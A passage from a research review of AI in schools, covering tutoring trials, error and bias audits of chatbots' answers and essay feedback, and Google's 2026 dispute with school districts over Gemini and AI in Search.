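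The review also includes favourable results for Coursemojo, a purpose-built product that adds AI questions and feedback to a school's existing English lessons. In two studies of American sixth graders, with 2,045 and 2,771 students, those who used it scored higher on state reading tests than those who had standard lessons. In the second study, however, Coursemojo users did no better on another widely used test, and neither study assigned students at random.

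The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) similarly concludes that generative AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide its use, but that students who hand their work to it without such guidance may perform better without learning more. The Turkish trial fits this conclusion well, but the Middlebury experiment fits it less well, because students there learned more from ordinary ChatGPT with no special guidance. The OECD's condition also concerns the teaching rather than the product, so a general chatbot in a well-planned Nigerian lesson meets it, while a purpose-built tutor does not if students ignore it.

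Meta-analyses of chatbots report more positive results, but the studies they pool are weaker. Wang and Fan (2025) pooled 51 experiments and found that ChatGPT improved learning on average, though results varied widely. Chung and colleagues examined the 44 that measured learning performance and found that about 70% lasted eight weeks or less. The typical group had only 35 to 37 students. De Simone and colleagues also cite the criticism that many such studies do not clearly define what the chatbot and comparison groups each did.

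Contractor and Reyes set stricter conditions, looking for randomised experiments with at least 50 students, a comparison group without AI and a test that students took unaided. They found 14. The largest gains came from small studies, such as 0.86 standard deviations for guided AI use among 95 undergraduates studying construction, and 0.67 among 187 dental students. Only four of the 14 had more than 500 students. Gains were about a quarter of a standard deviation in the Nigerian and Sierra Leonean trials. There was almost no effect in the Nottingham experiment, and neither chatbot in the Turkish trial improved exam scores. The Taipei trial does not meet the conditions because everyone in it had a chatbot.

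### The missing comparison

None of these trials compares a general model with a complete classic tutoring system. Researchers have compared classic tutors with ordinary lessons, and chatbots with textbooks, human tutors or other chatbots. The Stanford reviews don't include this comparison either, because they exclude tutoring systems that predate language models. Besides Eedi's hints, the nearest comparison in those reviews is a German study of 273 ninth graders by Becker and colleagues. A chatbot and a set of graded hints each made a physics problem less taxing and more enjoyable than a textbook page did.

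Students gained about 0.2 with Cognitive Tutor Algebra in its second year and 0.24 with Copilot in Nigeria, but the comparison groups differ too much for this small gap to show which kind of tool works better. The American students took a year-long algebra course in place of another one, while the Nigerians got extra English lessons on top of their usual ones.

Comparisons with human tutors give only a rough idea of how classic systems and general models compare with each other. The meta-analysis by Ma and colleagues found no significant difference between classic systems and human tutors, and *StudentBench* found that general models with two sets of written instructions matched human tutors for the GRE. But *StudentBench* counted two methods as equivalent if their gains differed by less than 0.25 standard deviations, so two methods could differ by as much as the whole second-year gain from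 Cognitive Tutor Algebra and still count as equivalent.

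## Errors and bias in what the models tell students and teachers

Average gains in test scores can hide mistakes that affect particular students. A chatbot may state something false, such as that x = 2 solves 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16. It may mark a correct line of a student's work wrong. Or it may give two students different feedback on the same essay because one of them is named Juan. These faults have different causes, and a model that passes a test for one can fail a test for another.

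### How false statements arise

A language model generates likely text, which is not always true. Delikoura and colleagues describe several ways models produce false statements, called hallucinations. The training data may contain falsehoods or too little about the topic. The model may also misinterpret the question or merge several facts into one wrong claim. A false answer is usually worded as fluently as a correct one, so a student can't detect the error from the style.

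Many chatbots now search the web before answering, but when the model summarizes the results, it can still misrepresent a page or mix in something from its training.

The simplest way to measure errors is to ask questions with known answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Math Tutoring* used an existing algebra tutor to check models' solutions automatically, and also had people ask the models for help and then examine the replies. Both checks are useful because a chatbot can reach the right answer through a wrong step.

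### How often the answers are wrong

Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) gives recent figures on AI that many children use without choosing to. Between 19 May and 1 July 2026, testers used accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old to examine AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, and AI Mode, a chatbot inside the search page. Users cannot turn off either feature.

AI Mode completed all 180 assignments the testers gave it, half of them mathematics problem sets and half humanities essays. This shows that the tool will do students' homework, but not how accurately. The accuracy figures come from other tests.

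| Test | AI Overview | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts, such as current officeholders, answered correctly | 85–90% | 90–100% |
| News from the previous few days, fully accurate | about 75% | about 75% |
| False assumption in the question, rejected | about 50% | about 80% |

If answers are 90% accurate and errors are independent, a student who looks up ten facts has about a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The last row covers questions such as what the Supreme Court had ruled "last Thursday" on student data privacy. The Court had made no such ruling, but AI Overview described a unanimous one and named a defendant.

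Ninety-two percent of answers to history questions were at least adequate. But when testers repeated a question, the answer differed in accuracy, depth or perspective 43% of the time, so a teacher who types in a student's question may not see the answer the student saw.

Google told Education Week that the testers had used a "narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries". It also said that it could not reproduce many of the answers, according to PBS News' *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*. The objection to the queries is fair for the questions with false assumptions, which the testers designed as traps, but much weaker for the questions about known facts. Google's failure to reproduce the answers is weak evidence against the findings, because answers vary between searches and Google told Common Sense Media that it had since made changes to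 address some of the prompts.

Error rates depend heavily on the task. In the British LearnLM trial, where the model worked from prepared notes on each mistake, tutors found factual errors in about 0.1% of messages.

Training a model to tutor does not necessarily make it more accurate. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) found that even its best version of Qwen3-8B, a small model, often copied a wrong number from the problem or the student's solution. With the bracket error, for example, a model might build its next hint on 6x + 4. GPT-5 scored well for factual accuracy, with GPT-5 itself as the grader, but often gave away the full solution. SocraticLM, a model tuned for teaching, often asked questions that had little to do with the student's mistake.

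### Judging a student's work

A model can solve a problem correctly and still misjudge a student's correct solution. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars used in many bridges. The models had to solve the problems, find errors in flawed solutions, and stand by a correct solution when a student wrongly objected.

The models differed most in how they handled the objections. Some almost never rejected correct work on problems they had solved themselves, while others often did. A model's skill at solving the problems only partly predicted whether it would give in to an objection. The researchers used one wording for the objection and ran each model once. They also did not check how often the models would have rejected the correct work without an objection, so some of the failures may have been marking errors.

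Marking essays adds the problem of deciding how strict to be. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared 12 models as if they were human examiners, using 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, and 1,400 essays by American students. The models' marks had similar correlations with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest model's marks on the Brazilian essays averaged 219 points below the most lenient model's, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. An essay that got 600 from the most lenient model could get about 380 from the strictest and fall below a pass mark of 500.

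On the American essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the strictest and most lenient of 11 markers will usually be further apart than two markers. After allowing for that, the models' strictness still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human markers'.

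Each of the five version changes that Sunkavalli tested also made marking stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points. If a school used one version in autumn and the next in spring, its students' scores could rise or fall even if their writing had not changed. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the study, so the exact gaps are out of date, but each replacement could shift marks again.

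Asking several models the same question may not reliably catch errors. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) gave 16 leading models transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models' judgements were confident and agreed with one another, but were a poor guide to what matters for students' learning.

### Negation, spelling and mixed languages

A model can mark certain kinds of answer badly with little effect on its overall accuracy. For example, "potential energy does not increase with height" is wrong, but it shares nearly all its words with the correct answer, "potential energy increases with height". Hooshyar and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Karumbaiah and colleagues, *Evaluating Behaviors of General Purpose Language Models in a Pedagogical Context*, found hidden failures of this kind in language models that assessed student essays. The models struggled with negation and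 with multilingual writing.

Behaviour analysis tests a model's marking by changing one feature of an answer in a way that should have a known effect. Adding "not" should turn a right answer into a wrong one, while adding a Spanish phrase should not change the mark. *AIBAT* (Karumbaiah, Yin and Bharadwaj, 2025) presents a tool that lets teachers run such tests on answers like those their own students write. The 14 teachers who tried it liked being able to check the model's decisions, but the study did not measure how often the models failed.

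*Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to 5,875 essays by American students in grades 7 to 10. The researchers told GPT-4o to mark each essay out of 100 for content and to ignore language errors. A program then inserted spelling mistakes, Spanish nouns, Spanish words that resemble English ones (such as "océano"), or phrases that mixed the two languages. It changed between 20% and 80% of the places where each alteration was possible, and GPT-4o marked the essays again.

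Every kind of change affected the marks, although with so many essays even a tiny effect would be statistically significant. Average marks fell for all but the weakest quarter of essays. Spelling mistakes lowered marks the most, partly because the program could insert them in any word.

In the weakest quarter of essays, some marks rose sharply and others fell sharply, which the average didn't show. After the program inserted words such as "océano" in 40% of the possible places, one essay's mark fell from 45 to 0 and another's rose from 15 to 60. These were among the most extreme cases in a group of 1,767, but marks in this group generally changed more than when GPT-4o marked the same essay twice. Students who are still learning English would therefore get less reliable marks, even if the average looked fair. However, real students don't mix languages at random, and companies have since replaced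 GPT-4o with stronger models.

### The same essay with a different student

The clearest test for bias is to keep the work the same and change only the information the model is given about the student. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) ran this test on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth graders, using four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B). They prompted each model to write feedback as a middle school English teacher, either with no information about the student or with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American."

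When a student was labelled as an English learner, the models commented more on spelling, tense and vocabulary, and less on evidence and argument. Feedback for students labelled Hispanic shifted in a similar way, although the prompt contained nothing about their English. When students were labelled Black, the models used words such as "powerful" and "great" more often and criticised their claims and evidence less. The models used "love" and "empathy" more often in feedback for girls.

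To measure these shifts, the researchers found the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each label. They then calculated those words' share of the feedback, leaving out common words and words specific to the essay topic.

| Label added to the prompt | Share with no label | Increase with the label (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 4.3 |
| English learner | 4.9% | 3.8 |
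| Learning disability | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 2.0 |
| Black | 1.0% | 1.9 |
| Asian | 2.4% | 1.4 |
| Female | 6.1% | 0.6 |

The table probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers counted the words in the same feedback they had chosen them from. The content of the comments is stronger evidence. Some differences may be reasonable, since a teacher might well give an English learner more help with grammar. Giving a student less criticism because of race is much harder to justify. The study did not test whether the feedback led to worse revisions.

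When the researchers replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same language appeared, but the differences were much smaller and less consistent. This matters for schools because a chatbot will often receive a student's name, but it receives a label only if a teacher types one or the software adds it from school records. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones need to be tested separately.

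Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, changed gendered words in essays. Replacing "he" with "she" altered the models' feedback, with small to medium effect sizes. Models differed in how they responded to explicit statements of gender. Feedback on the female versions was often more directive ("Avoid overly complex sentences"), while feedback on the male versions left more choice ("You could develop...").

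Tan and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their audit, feedback for girls contained more words like "consider" and "may", while feedback for boys contained more direct suggestions beginning with "try". Both audits show that a student's gender can change the feedback, but they don't support a general claim about which sex gets the gentler tone.

Evidence on grades and lesson plans is more limited. Delikoura and colleagues cite work in which prompts with male names received more confident or positive assessments than the same prompts with female names. Tan and colleagues cite a study in which models selected stereotyped learning content according to a student's race, gender, disability, income or national origin. In its January test of Gemini for schools, Common Sense Media found subtle biases in lesson plans and grades that the software had assigned without understanding the marking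 criteria.

A model that does well on one bias test can also do poorly on another. In Common Sense Media's tests of Google's search, AI Mode scored 5 out of 5 for avoiding assumptions such as that a surgeon is a man. It scored 1.45 on another test, which describes an ambiguous situation where the right response is to decline to guess. AI Mode usually answered with a stereotype.

### Where bias enters

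Hooshyar and colleagues, drawing on work by Lee and others, trace bias through each stage of a model's development. Web text contains stereotypes and covers some groups more than others. Developers use their own judgement when they filter it, and training can then strengthen the patterns that remain. The people who rate the model's answers bring their own biases, as Resnik pointed out. Tests before release can miss bias if they leave out the relevant students or situations.

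An education company can add bias later through further training, the documents its software retrieves, or standing instructions. Even telling a model to act as a teacher can change its tone, and Delikoura and colleagues cite work in which assigning a model a role sometimes increased stereotyping.

Schools and developers have the most control over this last stage. In the essay audit, the label in the prompt often had ten times as much effect on the feedback as the student's real characteristics. Leaving race and gender out of the prompt is therefore an obvious but incomplete precaution, because models can infer some of this information from the writing.

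When Tan and colleagues told the models that a student "does not meet academic standards", the models concentrated on spelling and grammar. For a student who "exceeds" them, they suggested ways to develop the argument. The language model in a hybrid tutor could respond to a general verdict on a student in the same way. The tutor could reduce this risk by giving the model only the estimate that the current problem requires, such as the one for multiplying out brackets.

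### Corrections that have worked

Particular faults may be correctable even if, as Resnik argues, bias is inseparable from language models. The best-tested remedy for uneven marking is to have people mark a sample of essays and adjust the model's scores to match. Sunkavalli found that a sample of 30 to 100 essays was enough to remove most of the error that this adjustment can correct. In the worst case, the share of false fails at a pass mark fell from 56% to 10%. The adjustment also removed an apparent 133-point decline that came entirely from a change of version. It did not remove disagreements in the models' scores for individual essays.

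Re-marking the same 20 essays at intervals detected four of the five version changes. Having a model mark an essay several times and averaging the results made the mark more stable but no more accurate. Asking separately about each quality, such as grammar or argument, halved the tendency for one overall impression to influence all the marks.

To catch false statements, a developer can add software that checks the reasoning. *LeanTutor* (2026) translates a student's proof into a formal language that a computer can verify, then uses a language model to write the feedback. Evaluators who did not know which system had written each comment rated LeanTutor's feedback on 21 incorrect proofs as more accurate and relevant than the plain model's. The test included only proofs that the software had successfully translated.

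Better training data can improve models' bilingual abilities. *Improving Bilingual Capabilities of Language Models to Support Diverse Linguistic Practices* (2024) trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo further on artificial examples in English, Spanish and a mixture of the two, and both models then did significantly better in all three. None of these experiments tested a way to reduce stereotyped praise or criticism.

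### Teachers' repair work

In practice, schools rely mostly on teachers to catch mistakes, which uses up some of the time AI is supposed to save. Hooshyar and colleagues cite research showing that teachers spend significant time reviewing, repairing and reworking what the tools produce. *Fixing teachers' problems?* (Ljungqvist, Sonesson and Selwyn, 2026), an interview study of Swedish teachers, describes this work as often hidden. As well as correcting facts, teachers have to make judgements about teaching and about what is right for a class.

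How much teachers need to fix AI output varies by task. *A qualitative interview study exploring when generative AI supports and fails* draws on interviews with 30 teachers in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States. AI helped with some tasks with little effort from the teacher, but other tasks needed substantial work. Language limitations or school policy prevented teachers from using it for the rest. In New Zealand, the Education Review Office's *Ready or not* also reports that AI can reduce workload but that schools are struggling with its reliability and accuracy.

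Interviews can show what the work involves, but not how many hours it takes. Estimates of the time AI saves should subtract the time spent checking its output. If a teacher would have taken 40 minutes to write a quiz but spends 25 minutes correcting a chatbot's draft, the saving is 15 minutes.

Companies and teachers tend to worry about different problems. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) interviewed people at six education-technology providers and 23 educators between November 2023 and February 2024 for *Don't Forget the Teachers*. The providers focused on faults in the output, such as false statements and biased or toxic text. The educators felt most able to handle those faults themselves and worried more about wider effects, including extra work and less learning.

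The teachers' confidence is reasonable for a false date or a wrong sum, but less so for bias. A teacher who reads one friendly comment calling a student's story "powerful" has nothing to correct. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares feedback on many essays with the labels changed, which no teacher has time to do while marking.

### England's 2020 grades and human bias

The algorithm that replaced England's cancelled A-level exams in 2020 shows how software built for education can treat students unfairly. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator Ofqual's algorithm then used each school's past results to help decide how many students would get each grade, and the ranking to decide which students got them.

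An outstanding student at a school with a weak record could therefore miss a top grade because earlier students had not earned one. In very small classes the algorithm relied on teachers' grades, which were generally more generous. This helped private schools, where small classes are more common. Almost 40% of grades were lower than teachers had estimated. Within days of publishing the results, the government gave way to protests and let students have their teachers' grades where these were higher.

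The unfairness came from the data and rules the designers had chosen. Ofqual had published the method, so critics could explain how it disadvantaged particular students. With a language model, they would have had to infer the cause by changing the inputs and comparing the results.

Other software built for schools has failed too. Harvey and colleagues cite evidence that AI-based education products have discriminated by race, gender and disability. But a designer who knows exactly what a tool should measure can try to exclude everything else. *NLP-Enabled Automated Assessment of Scientific Explanations* describes PyrEval, a program that assesses middle school science writing. Its developers wanted it to assess the science without penalising non-standard grammar.

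Human teachers can be biased too. In 2020, teachers in England submitted grades that were, overall, well above those of earlier years. Tan and colleagues summarise research in which teachers, especially White teachers, gave minority students more praise and less useful criticism, partly for fear of seeming racist. Other studies found that teachers assumed boys were better at mathematics and expected less of students with learning disabilities or limited English. The models' feedback shows very similar biases, presumably because people with these biases wrote much of the training text.

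The audits of feedback did not give the same labelled essays to teachers, so they can't show whether a teacher would treat a student more fairly. A biased model can affect far more students than one biased teacher. A model is also easier to test for bias, because it can mark the same essay under eight different labels without the earlier markings influencing the later ones.

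## How companies shape what schools adopt

A district could run tests like these before letting a chatbot comment on students' essays, but only if it decides when to introduce the chatbot. Hooshyar and colleagues call the language models in schools "company-driven", which raises the question of who makes that decision. Companies influence it in several ordinary ways, most of which also give schools something they want.

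### Free tools inside familiar software

Schools buy most of their specialised software. At an illustrative price of $20 per student, a purpose-built mathematics tutor would cost a district of 10,000 students $200,000 a year. Before spending that much, officials usually compare bids and ask each seller for evidence, but schools can adopt a free product without this process.

Google's *AI and learning* describes "no-cost AI tools in Google Classroom" for lesson planning and paperwork. Google (2026) is also working with the Princeton Review on free practice tests for the ACT and GRE admissions exams. OpenAI launched a free ChatGPT workspace for American teachers in November 2025 and promised not to charge until June 2027. By then, teachers may have built many of their lessons around the product, and a school that would have refused the price at the start may pay it to avoid redoing those lessons.

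Bundling means attaching a new product to one the customer already has. Google (2026) describes an example in Classroom, where a "Learn with Gemini" option appears when a student points at an assignment that is due soon. Starter prompts can load the title, the instructions and the teacher's materials, so the student doesn't have to copy anything. To use a rival tutor, the student would probably have to leave Classroom, sign in somewhere else and explain the assignment. This convenience helps students, but it also gives Gemini an advantage unrelated to how well it teaches.

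Bundling also has the best evidence of affecting what teachers use. According to Wespieser's account of the English polls, teachers depend on general-purpose tools partly because the tools are built into Microsoft or Google software that the school has already approved.

### Features that are on unless someone objects

A default setting determines what happens in schools that make no decision. Suppose 10% of districts want a chatbot for students, 10% don't, and 80% haven't discussed it. Without any change in those opinions, 90% of districts will have the chatbot if the company turns it on by default, and 10% will if the company leaves it off.

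*Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) compares the different choices companies had made as of the start of September.

| Product | Access for school students |
|---|---|
| Gemini in Google Classroom | All ages; on by default where the district had already allowed Gemini |
| Microsoft Copilot | Age 13 and over; off until an administrator turns it on |
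| ChatGPT | Not in the free teacher workspace; a version for teenagers runs on personal accounts |
| Claude | None; Anthropic bars minors and limits its classroom product to teachers |

Microsoft's choice shows that a large company can offer schools a chatbot without turning it on for them. Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, describes Google's approach as "adoption, rather than permission" in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. The institute had rated Gemini for schools a high risk in January.

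### Training that companies pay for

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a national union, announced an academy to train teachers in AI, funded with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy planned to reach 400,000 teachers over five years for less than $60 each. That is a small expense for companies that want teachers to be comfortable with their products, but the academy would also provide training that many districts had not.

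Sponsored training can narrow what teachers think AI is, even if nobody recommends a brand. A course on writing prompts and checking a chatbot's answers is useful, but it gives teachers no practice in reading a learner model's estimates or judging whether a tutoring system chooses sensible problems. The OECD found that AI use is higher where more teachers have had training, but this doesn't show whether it matters who pays for the training.

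Accepting company money has not made organisations agree with the companies. New York City's teachers' union is a partner in the academy, yet the union's president wants the district to demand safeguards before buying from AI companies. Google hosted a New York City schools event for AI Literacy Day in spring 2026, but the district announced its moratorium that September. Training may have more influence on individual teachers' habits, though that influence is harder to see.

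### Agreements with governments

A national agreement settles the choice of tool for many schools at once. The best-known example is Estonia's AI Leap, which the state runs with private partners. For the 2025–26 school year, the organisers planned to provide ChatGPT and training to about 20,000 upper secondary students and 3,000 teachers. They had negotiated with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Other governments have made similar deals. Greece agreed with OpenAI in September 2025 to try ChatGPT in secondary schools. Two months later, Iceland and Anthropic announced a national pilot of Claude for teachers only. In December 2025, El Salvador announced the largest of these agreements, under which Elon Musk's xAI would bring its chatbot Grok to more than a million students in over 5,000 public schools within two years.

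Governments can get better terms than a single school could. OpenAI worked with local education experts to adapt ChatGPT for Estonia, though teachers and students there reviewed it poorly, according to Brookings. A small country also has some bargaining power with a company that wants an example to show other ministers. But a bad choice affects every participating school, and if all of them start together, researchers have no similar schools without the tool for comparison.

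Estonia fits poorly with the claim that companies push better tools aside. Hooshyar's group has tested learner models on Estonian pupils for years, so the country had the expertise to consider an alternative to chatbots. But the group's latest knowledge-tracing experiment used mathematics data from 167 sixth graders. A ministry looking for a tool that 20,000 students could use in every subject within months would have found several chatbots and probably no purpose-built system that broad.

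### Evaluations by the seller

Companies produce much of the research that officials read about their products. Google designed the arena in which experts preferred Gemini, and it ran the British and Sierra Leonean trials with partners. In November 2026, Google published a 29-page report on AI in education on the same day it announced its new rules for schools. Keith (2026) reports in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had asked the company a week earlier to explain its research.

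When a company funds research on its own product, it mainly influences which questions the researchers study. Google's arena, for example, can help an official choose between chatbots but not decide whether a chatbot is the right kind of tool. A seller also has little reason to pay for a comparison with a cheaper or older product that might win. Company funding does not make a result false, however. The trial in Sierra Leone would not have happened without it, and Google and Eedi published the flaws that human tutors found in LearnLM's messages.

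### How "AI" comes to mean a chatbot

These methods reinforce one another. A school leader might first encounter AI as a new button in Classroom, then attend a workshop on prompts, hear that a foreign ministry has signed with OpenAI, and read a study that ranks chatbots, all without anyone mentioning knowledge tracing. The leader could reasonably conclude that a school's decision about AI is only about which chatbot to allow.

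Advertising adds to the confusion between general-purpose models and purpose-built tools. Google describes its learning tools as "purpose built", and Mennuti calls them "AI grounded in learning science". Both descriptions have some basis, since Google trained Gemini on tutoring examples, but Gemini remains a general-purpose model without a learner model. An official who has read that purpose-built tools are safer could buy Gemini believing it is one of them.

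Opponents often equate AI with generated text too. Parents and districts talk about turning off "AI" when that is all they mean, and the filter in Los Angeles blocks whatever it classifies as an AI tool. It is clearer that companies have reinforced this confusion than that they created it. No study has traced officials' beliefs to company marketing, some of the confusion predates ChatGPT, and ChatGPT became famous among students before most schools had any agreement with OpenAI.

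### Gemini reaches younger students

Google announced in 2025 that Gemini would be on by default for school students but, according to Torney, did not follow through. It announced a similar plan in June 2026 and notified administrators on 4 August. On 10 August, the Gemini tab began to appear in Classroom for students of all ages. Until then, it had been on only for those aged 18 or over.

The tab appeared only where administrators had already given students access to Gemini or to Gemini Notebook, a study tool that works from documents the user selects. Where a district had turned off Gemini in Classroom for students, it stayed off. In other districts, existing permission for one Gemini product counted as permission for another in Classroom, the software where students get their homework.

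Jiang found that schools were unprepared. The principal of a high school in Plymouth, Ohio, learned of the change from a news story, although Ohio had just begun requiring every district to have an AI policy. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, objected that schools normally have time to weigh a new feature but now have to manage change "whenever the tech industry decides we have to deal with it".

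Google replied that the June announcement had given schools time and that administrators could turn Gemini off whenever they liked. Much of that time, however, fell in the summer holidays. Administrators could indeed turn Gemini off, but this protects a school only if someone there knows about the feature.

### Search without AI is not on offer

On 2 September New York and Los Angeles announced restrictions on student use of generative AI. Two months later Google changed its policy, giving schools more control over Gemini and less over Search. Chris Phillips, the Google vice president in charge of education, set out the new policy on 3 November in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026).

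*Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's announcement that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would be off for school students "until school administrators explicitly turn them on". Google said it had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, and that "schools should have control over AI in their classrooms".

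This was a concession on Gemini, because it reversed the default that had caused the complaints in August. It had the opposite effect on Search, because the version that administrators could turn on would include AI Overview, the generated summary above the results. Phillips told reporters that a school that "simply wants AI off" has "the choice to not have Search on at all", according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools* (2026). The change was due to start in January.

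Google clarified on X the same day that schools could refuse Gemini and Gemini Notebook and still keep Search, contrary to some headlines, which suggested that any district without Gemini would lose Search. Schools could not refuse AI Overview or AI Mode, the chatbot inside Search.

The company's second concession was to bring Guided Learning into Search. If a student pastes in a physics problem, Search will respond with prompts that lead the student through it step by step "without going directly to the answer". Google planned to try this in selected American schools in November and adjust it after hearing from teachers. Ross (2026), in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, reports that districts will have two settings, neither of which removes AI. One offers open-ended AI chat, and the other replaces the chat with Guided Learning.

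In August, districts that took no action got Gemini by default. If a district takes no action in January, it will lose Search and teachers will complain. The quickest way for an administrator to restore Search will also turn on the AI.

### Los Angeles, Congress and the courts

The decision quickly drew criticism. Lila Byock of Schools Beyond Screens called it "bullying", and Senator Ed Markey said it put schools in an "impossible position", as CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026) reports. On 11 November, students, teachers and parents protested across the street from a Google office in Chicago, according to Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026).

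Los Angeles had already disabled AI Mode on students' devices at the start of the school year. At a school board committee on 13 November, board member Kelly Gonez accused Google of trying to "hold school districts hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). By the following Monday, the district had blocked AI Overview too. ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026) reports that the district made no announcement and probably used another company's software to block it. The district described the step as temporary.

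On 1 December, parents from eight states sued Google in federal court in Texas. They are asking for an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products and are not seeking money. Google said it builds tools to support learning, "not maximize screen time or engagement", and would review the claims, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026).

The same day, nearly 40 members of Congress, led by three Democrats, asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google. They asked whether the company "is using its search monopoly to entrench its AI products" (Charles, 2026, *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation*). They also asked Google to offer students search without AI and to disclose what data its education tools collect. Incoming members of Congress also sent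 Google a letter, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, and New York's city council plans a hearing.

Google had not withdrawn the policy as of early December. Altavena (2026) reports in *A big fight over a little box of text* that Chicago's school district, as well as Los Angeles's, resisted it, and that software companies were competing to sell districts a workaround.

### Whether Search and AI can be separated

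Phillips gave a technical reason: "Search and AI are deeply integrated." This is true in the sense that Google has used machine learning to interpret searches and rank pages since 2015. No district is asking Google to stop doing that, but the districts object to two features that students can see, the summary and the chatbot.

Ross points out that Google may be able to offer search without generated text even though the two are integrated. Existing workarounds support this. Los Angeles removed the summary over a weekend, and Fairfax County in Virginia has developed plug-ins that do the same. In 2024, Google added a filter that shows only links to web pages. Hiding a summary is easier than running a separate search engine for schools, and an outside tool may stop working whenever Google redesigns the page. Still, the evidence suggests that the integration is a product decision that Google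 could change at some cost.

The lawmakers' letter follows a federal judge's 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The lawmakers also accuse Google of using that dominance to "leap-frog" companies that sell AI tutoring, by "forcing Guided Learning into Google Classroom". This accusation is overstated, because the November policy lets schools leave Gemini in Classroom off and still use Classroom. It fits Search much better, because a district can't use Search without also getting a product it doesn't want.

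### What teachers and companies count as harm

Schools also lose influence when companies decide which problems to fix. The education-technology providers Harvey and colleagues interviewed concentrated on technical harms, which a company can measure from the model's output alone. For example, engineers can count false dates, toxic remarks or leaked names and reduce them.

The educators were more concerned about harms that become visible only in a school. They worried that students would learn less and have less contact with other people, that teachers would have more work and less control over it, and that existing inequalities between students would grow. Detecting these harms requires observing how students and teachers use the tool over time. For example, a chatbot that correctly solves 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16 for a student would pass an accuracy check, even if the teacher wanted the student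 to solve it.

The researchers recommend giving educators a central role in design. Their sample was small, and they finished the interviews in February 2024, before tutor modes existed. Those modes address one of the educators' main worries, which suggests companies can respond to such criticism. Google's controls still do little about workload, and the August rollout is an example of the loss of control the educators feared.

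The providers in this study sold products for education, so the narrow view of harm isn't limited to companies that started outside education. Any seller will find it easier to fix problems it can measure in-house.

### Schools with little money

Free tools matter most to schools that can't afford paid ones, but these schools are often the least prepared to judge the tools they adopt. In a RAND survey from autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty American districts had trained teachers to use AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. A default that relies on someone reviewing each new feature therefore suits low-poverty districts better.

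Money also affects how much control a school gets. The Gemini tab comes with all three editions of Google's education software, including the free one, but schools need a paid edition and Chromebooks to lock students into Guided Learning, its tutor mode. A poor school can therefore have the chatbot but no way to keep students in that mode. Fairfax County, which could develop its own plug-ins, is one of the richest counties in the United States.

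Free tools can help poor schools. Students in the Nigerian trial made clear gains with Copilot, which cost their schools nothing. But the schools also had trained teachers and the researchers' prompts, which a free offer may not include.

### Who gains, and who can refuse

Google benefits mostly indirectly from giving schools free software. Students learn to work in its products, some schools upgrade to paid editions, and the company learns from pilots how teachers and students respond. According to the parents' lawsuit, Chromebooks are in about 80% of American classrooms. A company with that reach can offer Gemini to a large audience at little extra cost, while a rival would have to persuade districts one at a time.

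Schools also get software they would otherwise have to buy, and administrators can set rules for school accounts that they can't set for students' personal accounts. Michael Martin, the Ohio principal, says nearly all of his students already have Gemini on their phones, so refusing it at school would not keep them from using it. The term "company-driven" omits students' own choices, which have driven adoption at least as much as company deals have.

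Districts' freedom to refuse Google's AI features changed during the dispute. In August, any administrator who noticed the Gemini tab could turn it off. Ross notes that from January, a district that refuses AI Overview will lose Google Search but keep Classroom, Docs and Drive. A district could use another search engine, but it would first have to check that search engine's AI features, privacy practices and compatibility. Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer in Los Angeles, told the board committee that the district was not bound to Google's products.

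Leaving Google altogether would be much harder, because students' work, teachers' lessons and the laptops all depend on it. Rudra (2026), in *Schools That Say No to Google's AI Will Be Saying Goodbye*, notes that schools in six German states can choose an open-source cloud service. They have that option because public authorities arranged it before individual schools needed it. Few American districts could set up an alternative alone by January.

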